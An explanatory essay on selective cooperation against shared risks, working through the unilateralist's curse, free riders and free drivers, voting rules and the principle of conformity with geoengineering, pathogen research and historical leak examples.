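# Cooperating with some actors and opposing others to reduce a shared risk

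## Why a shared goal does not settle whom to work with

States, companies, scientists and campaigners who want to reduce the same danger often disagree about how to do it, and some leave the work to others. Selective cooperation means working with some of these actors and opposing others, depending on what each does or is likely to do. The subject draws on economics, game theory, moral philosophy and the study of social movements. Many of its examples come from climate change, and others come from pandemics and artificial intelligence.

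*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. All twenty are trying to serve the common good, and each considers separately whether to release them. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

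Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a ballpark figure of eight billion dollars a year for offsetting this century's projected warming by releasing particles into the atmosphere, most likely from a fleet of modified high-altitude aircraft. The particles would have to block only about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight. He argues that a determined country with a medium-sized economy could therefore do this alone if nobody opposed it. Others would have reasons to oppose it, since it could deplete ozone, shift regional weather and weaken the resolve to cut emissions, and the oceans would continue to acidify.

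Each of the nineteen nations that decided against may be right to join the other eighteen in opposing the one that favours going ahead, if the aim is only to stop the aircraft. But the eighteen agree with it only on this one decision. One may have refused because it expects the monsoon to fail, another because a warmer climate suits its farmers, and several may be doing nothing about their own emissions. The lone nation may have cut its emissions further than any of them. Weitzman's own examples of such a nation include a Bangladesh facing inundation and an India whose crops have begun to wilt. On the larger goal of a tolerable climate, such a country could be the objector's best partner.

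### Three reasons for parting ways

Actors with a common goal may disagree about what to do because they estimate the facts differently. This is the only source of disagreement in the model that Bostrom and colleagues build around the aerosol case. Every nation wants the same thing and none has a biased estimate, but estimates contain random error, so the most optimistic nation goes ahead even when the release is a mistake (the "unilateralist's curse" of their title). The natural response is to share evidence. An objecting nation can exchange rainfall projections with the nation planning the release and find out where they differ.

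Discussion does not always resolve disagreements. Communication takes time and money, and the parties may not know who the others are. Sometimes disclosure is itself the disputed act, as when scientists cannot debate a dangerous finding about a virus without spreading it. Bostrom and colleagues add that disagreement often persists after everyone has had a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate together.

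Such a disagreement may persist because it was never wholly about facts. The philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument for students, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, but two people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict. Attitudes also determine which facts the parties treat as relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that a clearer understanding of a moral problem's nature would also make it clearer which methods could resolve it. As a rough test, the objecting nation can ask its opponent what finding would change its mind. If the answer is "none", exchanging more climate models will probably achieve little.

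If both nations accept the same forecast (harvests saved in one region, rains lost in another) but rank the outcomes differently, the better response is to bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) compares such bargains to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. People with different moral views can likewise make deals that each side considers an improvement by its own moral view. Two donors about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a political campaign would cancel each other out, so both might prefer to send the $2,000 to a charity they both like. In the aerosol case, the objectors could pay for sea walls and cut their emissions faster in return for a delay. But bargaining also rewards threats. A nation that never meant to release aerosols could prepare a fleet just to be paid to stop.

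The third reason is private gain. An actor may agree about the facts, and about what would be best for everyone, and still do less than its part because its part is burdensome. More evidence will not change what it does, because it already accepts the evidence. The remaining option is pressure, meaning a change in what the actor stands to gain or lose. Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, distinguishes three ways of getting people to contribute: removing the option of not contributing, penalizing those who don't, and changing what people want, for instance by spreading norms that make shirking shameful.

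Two cases blur the line between mistaken actors and selfish ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the aerosol paper, observes that a self-interested actor can do harm either because its interest diverges from the common good or because it has overestimated its own gain. In the second case, evidence can help even though the actor is purely selfish. Other actors hold back mainly because they do not want to be the "sucker" who contributes while others do not. Cullity cites research suggesting that this aversion can deter people from contributing even when they would benefit from doing so. Such an actor needs assurance that others will do their part, and penalizing it alone might only confirm its suspicion that they will not.

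Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a non-procedural resolution, and Bostrom and colleagues think that some vetoes presumably reflect national interest while others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. A government acting from either motive could have given the same defence. Punishing an honest dissenter removes a source of evidence, and continuing to reason with a shirker gives it more time, so it matters a good deal which mistake would do less harm.

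### Public goods, free riders, free drivers and coalitions

Private gain causes two opposite kinds of trouble, and economists have terms for both. A public good is, roughly, something that nobody can easily be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Cullity gives street lighting, lighthouses and clean air as standard examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that the economic definition depends on such features of the good and covers private as well as public provision. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good in this sense.

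A free rider benefits from others' efforts without contributing. A free driver can cheaply impose its preferred level of an intervention on everyone. A coalition is a group of actors, usually not all of those involved, who agree to coordinate their actions.

In an invented example, four nations can each cut emissions at a cost of 5 to themselves, and each cut benefits every nation, including the one that makes it, by 2. Any one of them can also release aerosols at a cost of 1. The release benefits that nation by 4 and harms each of the others by 2.

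| What happens | Each nation that acts | Each nation that does not | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | – | 0 | 0 |
| One nation cuts emissions | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three cut emissions as a coalition | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| All four cut emissions | 3 | – | 12 |
| One nation releases aerosols | 3 | −2 | −3 |

The four nations do best together when all of them cut emissions. Yet each nation is 3 better off not cutting, whatever the others do, because it saves 5 and loses only 2. Game theorists call this a many-party Prisoner's Dilemma. If three nations cut and the fourth does not, the fourth is a free rider and gets 6, whereas it would get 3 by joining. The three members of the coalition get only 1 each, but that is more than the zero they would get if nobody cut, so partial cooperation can be worth having even when somebody exploits it. Whether the members stay depends on what each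 would get by leaving, which is part of what economists mean by a coalition's stability.

Real cases are often less stark. Cullity notes that when contributors are few and the good is important, contributing can serve an actor's own interest. For example, people who would dodge a tax that funds the police might join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police. Similarly, a nation with much to lose from a disaster may act without waiting for others.

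The last row shows the free-driver problem. Nobody has to contribute anything, one nation benefits, and the group is worse off than if it had done nothing. Weitzman describes free riding and free driving as nearly opposite problems, since the first provides too little and the second too much, and stresses that climate change involves both. The objector in the aerosol case may therefore have to push some nations to do more and another to do less, and the allies it needs against the free driver may be the free riders whose inaction made aerosols look attractive.

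### From joint action to blocking

The objector's options range from joint action to blocking. In joint action, it shares the decision and the work with others, for instance by running a common programme to monitor the stratosphere. It can instead offer conditional help, such as money for flood defences for as long as the aircraft stay on the ground, or it can stand aside. It can also criticise publicly, by publishing its own estimate of the harm and naming the nation responsible. Penalties, such as tariffs or the loss of aid, go further by making the conduct more expensive. Blocking removes the choice altogether, through a veto, a closed airspace or force.

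Standing aside is not entirely neutral, because it can affect whether an initiative goes ahead. A bystander allows the initiative if one nation can carry it out alone, but stops it if everyone must take part, as with a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this second kind of abstention as the reverse of the problem that arises when one actor can go ahead alone. An actor that wants to keep out of a quarrel therefore needs to know how many participants the initiative requires to predict the effect of keeping out.

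The stronger measures also burden the party that uses them. Cullity describes penalties as exchanging one free rider problem for a more tolerable one, because the group now spends resources on watching and punishing that a willing group would have saved. Blocking by force could do more harm than the aerosols would; Weitzman warns that ungoverned geoengineering might lead to outright conflict. So an objector might rationally stop at criticism even when it is sure that the other side is wrong.

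The objector also does not have to choose one option per partner. It can fight the aerosol programme while building power lines with the nation that runs it. It can side with the eighteen on aerosols and press half of them over coal. But the issues may not stay separate. The lone nation may withdraw from the power lines in retaliation, or money it receives for them may free its own budget for aerosols. Whether the issues stay separate depends partly on the partner, and an objector will often have to find out by trying.

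Opposition can be open or covert. Open opposition is publicly declared resistance that the opponent knows about and can attribute, such as criticism, campaigning, refusal, penalties or blocking. Covert opposition would be tampering with the aircraft, or delaying a shipment of parts while claiming to be neutral. A penalty can deter only an actor that knows about it, and an opponent that knows the objection also knows what would end the opposition. Openness also lets others correct the objector's reasoning, which matters if the objector is the one who has misjudged the monsoon, and lets the eighteen judge whether the complaint is fair. Secrecy may still appeal to a weak party that fears retaliation, or to one whose declared resistance would make the opponent hurry. But if covert opposition is discovered, every other partner has reason to wonder what else is going on.

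### When the loss is permanent

Most public goods problems can be fixed later. A town that underfunds its street lights can buy more next year. But some losses from a catastrophe cannot be undone, and a society may not get a second chance to apply what it learned.

Bostrom and colleagues observe that acting on a mistaken estimate is worse when the act is irreversible. When acts are reversible, people waste resources undoing one another's work, perhaps for a long time. In the aerosol case, the carbon dioxide is harder to reverse than the aerosols. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5 °C, and Weitzman notes that the effect was gone within a year or two. His rule of thumb for carbon dioxide, based on calculations by Solomon and colleagues, is that if all emissions stopped at their peak, about 70 per cent of the excess over the pre-industrial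 concentration would remain after a hundred years, and about 40 per cent after a thousand. This suggests that the free riders, who attract less alarm, may be doing the more lasting damage, although releasing aerosols is still dangerous because a failed monsoon can kill people long before anyone grounds the aircraft.

Many of the people who will live with climate damage cannot bargain or impose penalties, because they are young or not yet born. Cullity therefore argues that climate change is a free rider problem among nations that persist over time but something worse among individuals. Today's old and rich people pass the harm on and are not worse off for it themselves. An appeal to a shared goal assumes that everyone involved stands to lose, but some of them may not.

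The lack of second attempts also changes how opposition can be used. In ordinary dealings, people learn over many rounds who keeps promises, and they punish those who do not. Punishment after an irreversible disaster repairs nothing, and there may be nobody left to carry it out. Objectors therefore have to act early, when it is hardest to tell whether the other side is mistaken, has different views or is selfish. The need to act early does not automatically favour blocking. Weitzman frames geoengineering as a choice between two errors, doing too much and doing too little, and a nation that grounded the aircraft during a runaway release of methane would be doing too little.

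## Acting on one's own judgment: the unilateralist's curse

In a unilateralist situation, any one member of a group can carry out or stop something that affects everyone. The nation that releases aerosols while nineteen others hold back is one example. Bostrom and colleagues cite the historical example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why such decisions go wrong more often than the quality of anyone's judgment would suggest.

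### The chance that somebody goes ahead

Suppose that each of N actors can undertake an initiative alone. The initiative's true value to the common good is V*, which may be positive or negative and which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus an independent random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Every actor cares only about the common good and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

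Now let the initiative be harmful. An actor will mistake it for a good one only if its error is larger than the harm, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V*). It therefore holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the initiative's true value V* is −1, each actor has a 0.159 probability of mistaking the initiative for a good one. With five actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^5, or 0.58. With twenty, as in the aerosol case, it is 0.97. (Bostrom and colleagues say the risk passes 50 per cent at four actors, but their formula gives 49.9 per cent.) Worse initiatives are less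 likely to go ahead, because each actor is less likely to mistake them for good ones. At V* = −2, each actor errs about 2 per cent of the time, and at least one of twenty errs 37 per cent of the time.

In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P, the probability that at least one actor undertakes the initiative, approaches 1 as the number of actors grows. The exception is when errors in judging the initiative's value have a maximum size and its harm exceeds that maximum, so that no actor could mistake it for a good one.

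If V* is +1, a good initiative is missed only when all five actors underestimate it enough not to act, which happens in about one in 10,000 cases. Extra actors therefore add a little benefit when an initiative is good and a lot of harm when it is bad. If an initiative is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, a single actor following its own estimate produces an average gain of 0.34. The average gain falls to 0.21 with five such actors and to 0.02 with twenty, which is barely better than never acting.

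### Vetoes fail in the same way

In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, and Baldr stays in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to illustrate what can be called the spoiler case, in which an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, so any one actor can stop it.

The same arithmetic applies when any of five actors can veto a plan worth +1. Each has a 0.159 probability of wrongly judging it harmful, so the probability that all five judge it correctly is 0.42. The plan therefore fails 58 per cent of the time, as often as the harmful plan went ahead when any actor could launch it.

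Rules that require two, three or four of the five to agree fall between these extremes. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) works out the general formula for a military coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate, some of whom may mistake an accident for an attack. Applied to the five actors here, the formula gives the following results.

| How many of the five must agree | Chance that a plan worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a plan worth +1 goes ahead |
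|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can act) | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (anyone can veto) | 0.01% | 42% |

An objector who can ground the aircraft is in the same position as the nation that wants to fly them, because blocking is also a unilateral act. It is no safer as a default. If any of the nineteen objectors could shut down an aerosol programme worth +1, and each decided on its own estimate, the programme would survive about 4 per cent of the time. Publishing a criticism is different because it leaves the decision with others and gives them the critic's evidence.

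A veto can still be the right rule when the possible harm is far greater than the possible benefit. If good and bad plans are equally common and the rate of misjudgment is the one in the table, giving each of the five a veto beats requiring four votes only when a bad plan does more than about 150 times as much harm as a good plan does good.

Other research also counts against the veto. According to *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, earlier theory and experiments had established that unanimity is a poor rule for pooling information. The paper itself argues for an exception when committee members gain or lose personally by how they vote. Under majority rule, a single vote often doesn't change the outcome, so members can leave the unpleasant vote to others. Unanimity makes this free-riding harder because it spreads responsibility for the outcome equally.

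### The highest estimate and the average one

The unilateralist's curse closely resembles the winner's curse in auction theory. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays. The expected overpayment grows with the number of bidders.

The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse, according to Bostrom and colleagues, but a bidder seeks value for itself and a unilateralist seeks value for everyone. A bidder also bears the loss from its own error, whereas Austin's error harmed his neighbours. With the errors of the worked case, the highest of five estimates exceeds the truth by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. All five actors are more likely than not to leave an initiative alone only if its true value is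 below about −1.1.

These results are compatible with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a standard argument for trusting groups. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are uncorrelated, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When V* is −1, the same five estimates lead to a mistake in 58 per cent of cases if the most optimistic member decides, 3 per cent if the majority decides, and about 1 per cent if the group acts on the average estimate.

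### Supposing that nobody else will act

Rational bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate. They ask what the item would be worth if their bid won, since the bid matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that unilateralists reason similarly, estimating the initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it and so their own decision settles the outcome.

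To calculate how much caution this requires, they also assume that the true values and the errors each follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. In this model, the actors know these distributions, know how many actors there are, and act only if their estimate exceeds a threshold they all share. The threshold that gives the best average result is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four.

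Initiatives vary in value as much as estimates vary in error, so a lone actor with an estimate of 0.54 should expect a true value of half that, 0.27, and go ahead. With a second actor present, the first actor's choice matters only if the other holds back. In that case the other's estimate must have been below 0.54, and this evidence against the initiative is just strong enough to bring its expected value down to zero. With four actors, an estimate of 1 would normally suggest a true value of 0.5, but assuming that the three others hold back also lowers that to zero.

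The 2013 working paper also gives a formula for adjusting one's estimate on learning that it is the highest, but the formula as printed produces no adjustment. It averages over every estimate the actor might have received, so the chance of being highest is 1/N whatever the true value is. The actor has to combine its actual estimate with the others' restraint, as the threshold calculation does.

The threshold makes a harmful plan much less likely to go ahead and a good plan only slightly less likely. If four actors use it, a plan worth −1 goes ahead 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and a plan worth +1 goes ahead 94 per cent of the time instead of nearly always. By symmetry, if any of four actors can veto a plan, each should veto it only when its estimate is below −1.

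The reasoning is harder to apply than it looks, because everyone else may be reasoning the same way. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* demonstrates this with a case from Bostrom and colleagues, in which HIV researchers have accidentally created an airborne strain and each must decide whether to publish. Each has a favourable or unfavourable impression of what publication would do. If the others publish whenever their impression is favourable, their silence means that all their impressions were unfavourable, so a researcher who notices this stays silent too. But if everyone always stays silent for this reason, silence is no longer evidence of the others' impressions, and each researcher should go back to trusting her own.

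The post takes its solution from work on juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). Each researcher with a favourable impression publishes with a certain probability, low enough that nobody could do better by switching to a different rule. With fifteen researchers, impressions that are right 75 per cent of the time, and equal losses from both kinds of mistake, that probability is about 15 per cent. A harmful paper then appears 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if every researcher follows her impression. A useful paper fails to appear 18 per cent of the time. Adding more researchers barely changes these figures. The post therefore has a point when it objects that informal discussions of the curse leave out the actors' irrationality. But even rational researchers publish the harmful paper far too often if they cannot talk to one another, whereas a majority vote among the fifteen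 would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Laboratory evidence

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people adjust in this way, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Others were economic games with members of the public. In every case, the people who could each impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

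People usually imposed events too often. They acted when their own information made an event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. This reluctance was typically the weaker tendency, but it reduced excessive imposing when only a few people could impose the event and they knew that the stakes were high.

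Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation written for a Santa Fe Institute course in July 2025, reconstructs the rules of one of the games, which involved two boxes. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one player imposes box B. Each player privately receives a tip that points to one box and has a stated reliability of 51 to 100 per cent.

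A lone player should impose box B whenever a tip favours it. If all reliabilities are equally likely, the best common threshold for acting on a tip is 67 per cent for two players, 74 per cent for three and 96 per cent for forty. In Baldava's approximation of how the human participants behaved, the threshold is about 76 per cent for three players and only 77 per cent for forty. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar adds 4.4 percentage points. The approximation is a rough fit to the data of Lewis and colleagues, so its exact values deserve little weight. It does suggest that people in small groups may already be cautious enough, and that the problem is that they don't become more cautious as the group grows.

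People do better in some other settings. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) in which individual jurors did respond to the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, although theory predicted the group verdicts less well. It also cites a study by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), which found that firms bid impressively rationally in United States federal auctions. Firms that bid repeatedly can learn from overpaying, but a government deciding whether to release aerosols would have no such practice.

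There seem to be no new laboratory tests of the unilateralist's curse from 2025 or 2026, but theorists have continued to study the underlying mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) models players who understand that others act on private information but ignore what that information implies about the facts. A parameter measures how much a player ignores these implications, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). A nation at 1 would correctly predict that nineteen others will hold back, but would not treat their restraint as evidence about aerosols.

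### When the assumptions fail

The errors in the model are independent, and real ones seldom are. If all five actors rely on the same faulty forecast, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one errs falls back to the 16 per cent of a single actor. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, it is about 41 per cent. Twenty nations that use three climate models between them may therefore behave more like three actors than like twenty. Shared errors also make consultation less useful. At the same correlation, the average of the five estimates is wrong about 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. (Bostrom and colleagues cite work by Ladha according to which majority voting can tolerate a certain amount of correlation.)

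Systematic bias also matters. When actors are optimistic, even one may be enough to launch a bad initiative. Pessimistic actors hold back too often, so the curse can be useful by partly offsetting their reluctance. Bostrom and colleagues think such cases may be rare. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues the opposite, pointing to the many pressures that already discourage people from acting alone, such as lost funding and the punishment of dissenters.

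Differences in aims matter more, because they affect what an actor can learn from the others' restraint. If a nation refuses to release aerosols because a warmer climate suits its farmers, other actors learn little about the monsoon from its refusal. An actor surrounded by such nations has less reason to doubt its own estimate, though it may have moral reasons to respect their interests. In the extreme case, each actor cares only about its own outcome and the others know nothing relevant to it, so an actor makes no mistake by ignoring the others' information. Even then, somebody will go ahead too often from the group's point of view, but it will be the actor with the most unusual preferences rather than the one with the largest error.

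Rival aims can also change the value of an initiative. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere could discover the same thing, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb. He then confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., set off the British bomb project. In the model, an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, but to Rotblat it mattered a great deal who built the bomb first. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

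If others can reverse an initiative, much of the danger disappears. Suppose that they always recognise a bad one and stop it after a tenth of the harm. If initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common, five independent actors now produce an average gain of 0.47 and a single actor 0.41, so having more actors is an advantage. This supposition is generous, because Bostrom and colleagues warn that bad consequences that are not obvious may occur before anyone notices the problem. Some initiatives cannot be reversed at all, such as publishing a secret, which readers cannot be made to forget. In 1979 the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

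The unilateralist's curse can also apply to the power to undo an action. If any of five nations can launch an aerosol programme and any of them can permanently ground it, the most pessimistic nation decides, and good programmes fail as often as they do under a veto. If a launch cannot be reversed, the most optimistic nation decides. If both steps can be reversed, the nations may keep undoing each other's work. A nation that intends to ground the aircraft on its own judgment should therefore prefer a block it can lift. Closing its airspace for six months leaves time to compare forecasts, while destroying the fleet would end the programme on the basis of its own estimate alone.

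## Deferring to a group, and deciding who belongs to it

Bostrom and colleagues respond to the curse with a rule they call the principle of conformity. It applies to an actor that wants to serve the common good and could launch or stop an initiative alone. Under the rule, such an actor should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone in its position did the same. The rule is meant to improve the average result over many cases, so a nation that follows it will sometimes hold back from a release that would have done good.

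The principle does not specify a method, and Bostrom and colleagues describe three. One is for the actors to pool their data and reasoning before anybody decides. In principle they might not need to share the data. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's current probabilities. But real governments start from different assumptions and cannot easily tell how confident the others really are.

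An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by assuming that nobody else will act and raising its threshold for acting accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do this calculation or express the value of a real initiative as a single number.

The remaining method is to defer in action only, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A nation can still believe that aerosols would help, publish its forecasts and argue for a new vote, but it keeps its aircraft on the ground because the group voted no.

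In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare the seemingly odd idea of acting against one's own best judgment for the common good to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's justification of authority. Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by deciding for herself. This also gives a test of whom to defer to. A nation that wants a tolerable climate should defer to a group if doing so is more likely to produce one than following its own judgment.

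A group also benefits when members who defer to its decisions keep their own opinions, because members who adopt the prevailing opinion before they vote add nothing to its combined judgment. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," and worries that those who fear unilateral action will try to suppress unconventional thinking too.

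### Comparing rules for five actors

Many rules of deference would remove the curse. Bostrom and colleagues start with a deliberately arbitrary one, in which the tallest actor follows its own estimate and the others do nothing. They compare it with other strategies for five actors, using the same error model as before. Applying that model to a plan worth +1 or −1 gives the results below. The last column assumes that good and bad plans are equally common.

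| Rule | Plan worth −1 goes ahead | Plan worth +1 goes ahead | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Each actor uses the best common threshold (about 1.13) | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |
| Everyone knows the true value | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

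The tallest-decides rule is equivalent to having only one actor. It removes the tilt towards action, but it ignores the other four actors' estimates and offers no protection if the tallest actor is biased.

Majority voting does well because the result depends on the median estimate. At least three of five actors vote yes exactly when the third-highest estimate is above zero. In this model, the median of five estimates has a standard error of 0.54, compared with 1 for a single estimate and 0.45 for the average of all five. The median is also right on average, unlike the highest estimate.

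Averaging the estimates does slightly better than voting in the table, but only because the model has no extreme errors. Suppose four nations put the value of a release at −1 and a software fault leads the fifth to put it at +50. The average is 9.2, so the group goes ahead, while a vote rejects the plan by four to one. A nation also can't gain by exaggerating in a vote, because every yes counts equally. Voting can also reduce bias if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

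A vote requires the actors to find one another and accept the result. Where they can't, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should act only if it expects a majority would vote in favour. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so these predictions will often be wrong. The rule still helps as long as the most enthusiastic actors realise they are unusually enthusiastic.

Actors can sometimes defer to an existing institution. After two studies were published that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and to seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped. National laws are less useful against a global risk, because if every nation defers to its own law, the most permissive nation decides how much risk all of them face.

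Actors can also create a procedure where none exists. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The microbiologists proceeded by consensus, which gets harder as a group grows. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models parties that can each secure a private gain by vetoing a plan, but gain more if nobody vetoes it. If the larger gain is twice the smaller, a party with one counterpart should accept the plan when it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to accept. With four counterparts it needs 84 per cent confidence in each, and with nineteen it needs 96 per cent. The calculation assumes that the parties choose independently,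 so talks like those at Asilomar could make agreement much easier.

### Who gets a vote

All these rules require a list of members. Bostrom and colleagues provisionally give a vote to every actor capable of undertaking the initiative, mainly because such actors are often easy to identify. They raise several problems with this choice but do not resolve them. These problems matter a great deal for selective cooperation, because a nation in the minority in one group may be in the majority in another.

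A group limited to actors with the capacity to act may exclude those who decided against acquiring it. In an invented example, twenty nations consider building aerosol fleets. Six like the idea and build them, while the other fourteen judge it dangerous and do not. Years later, five of the six fleet owners vote to fly. The plan wins five to one among the fleet owners, but it would probably have lost fifteen to five among all twenty nations. A nation deciding whether to defer to the fleet owners should also count the fourteen, because they had already judged the idea dangerous when they refused to build. Their refusals would carry less weight if they had been based on cost.

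Other excluded parties have a moral claim to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could undertake an initiative. Two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. In that case, a two-to-one vote among the agents seems a poor mandate.

But outsiders may not know enough to judge, and in the case of the airborne HIV strain, nobody could explain the method to them without releasing it. The 2013 working paper proposes an imaginary vote. The experts picture a public that knows the method, and ask whether that public would want them to release it in the actual world, where few people know it. This is hard to imagine, and the experts would have to avoid assuming that the voters would agree with them.

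There are also reasons to leave out some actors who can act. Suppose five nations could carry out a geoengineering project and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it might be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the other four when it won't make the same sacrifice. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept such votes in future.

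But excluding the fifth nation from the vote would not stop its aircraft. In the model behind the table, a plan worth −1 goes ahead 17 per cent of the time whether or not the four count the fifth nation's vote, compared with 3 per cent if the result binds all five. If the fifth nation is in favour, it flies anyway. If it is against, the plan needs votes from three of the other four in either case, because a tie counts as a no. So the four have to oppose the launch by some other means. They should still read the fifth nation's forecasts, which may be as accurate as anyone else's.

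Sometimes an outsider should hope that the members of a group break an agreement they have all made to be bound by it. The 2013 working paper gives the example of mafia bosses in a cartel. Any one of them could destroy it by withdrawing, so a boss who followed the principle of conformity would stay until most of the others wanted to leave. The bosses may even believe that they serve the common good, but society may be better off if each quits as soon as it suits him. An outsider who wants less crime has no reason to respect the cartel's internal votes and good reason to help the first boss who wants to leave.

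The same paper treats this as a general drawback of the principle, because it could strengthen already powerful groups by helping them coordinate. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, is a similar case. Most people cleared to read the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak them. Those likely to value the disclosure most, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, had no access to the papers.

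Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. This is plausible, but appealing to a wider group makes the principle easier to abuse, because almost any dissenter can find a group that would have agreed with them. An actor can guard against this by choosing the group before learning how its members would vote, and by asking whether it would accept the same group if the vote went the other way.

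### Objections from interested parties

The imagined vote of Ellsberg's colleagues also deserves less weight because, as a commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out, most of those who chose not to leak the papers had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed. They would probably have wanted secrecy even if publication served the public, so their silence was weak evidence that publication did not.

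An objection is evidence against a plan only to the extent that the objector would have been less likely to object to a good one. Suppose there are 200 plans, half of them good and half bad, and a disinterested critic objects to 90 of the bad plans and 30 of the good ones. Her objection to a plan raises the probability that it is bad from 50 per cent to 75 per cent, because 90 of the 120 plans she objects to are bad. An interested party also objects to 90 of the bad plans, but it objects to 80 of the good ones because they too would cost it money. Its objection raises the probability only to 53 per cent (90 out of 170).

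The interested party spots just as many bad plans as the critic, but its objections are less informative because it would have made most of them even if the plans had been good. Its consent is more informative than its objections. It accepts 10 bad plans and 20 good ones, so when it raises no objection, the probability that the plan is bad falls from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. A coal exporter's opposition to a climate treaty should therefore change few minds, but its support should impress people who doubt the treaty is worthwhile.

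It takes ten such interested parties, all objecting on the basis of separate evidence, to raise the probability to 76 per cent, about as far as the one critic does. If they all repeat the same trade association's report, they count for little more than one interested party. Another comment on the essay illustrates this with a religion whose followers make up 90 per cent of the population and all take their opinion on some topic from one guru. A head count would make an action the guru dislikes look unilateral, even if the remaining 10 per cent follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong.

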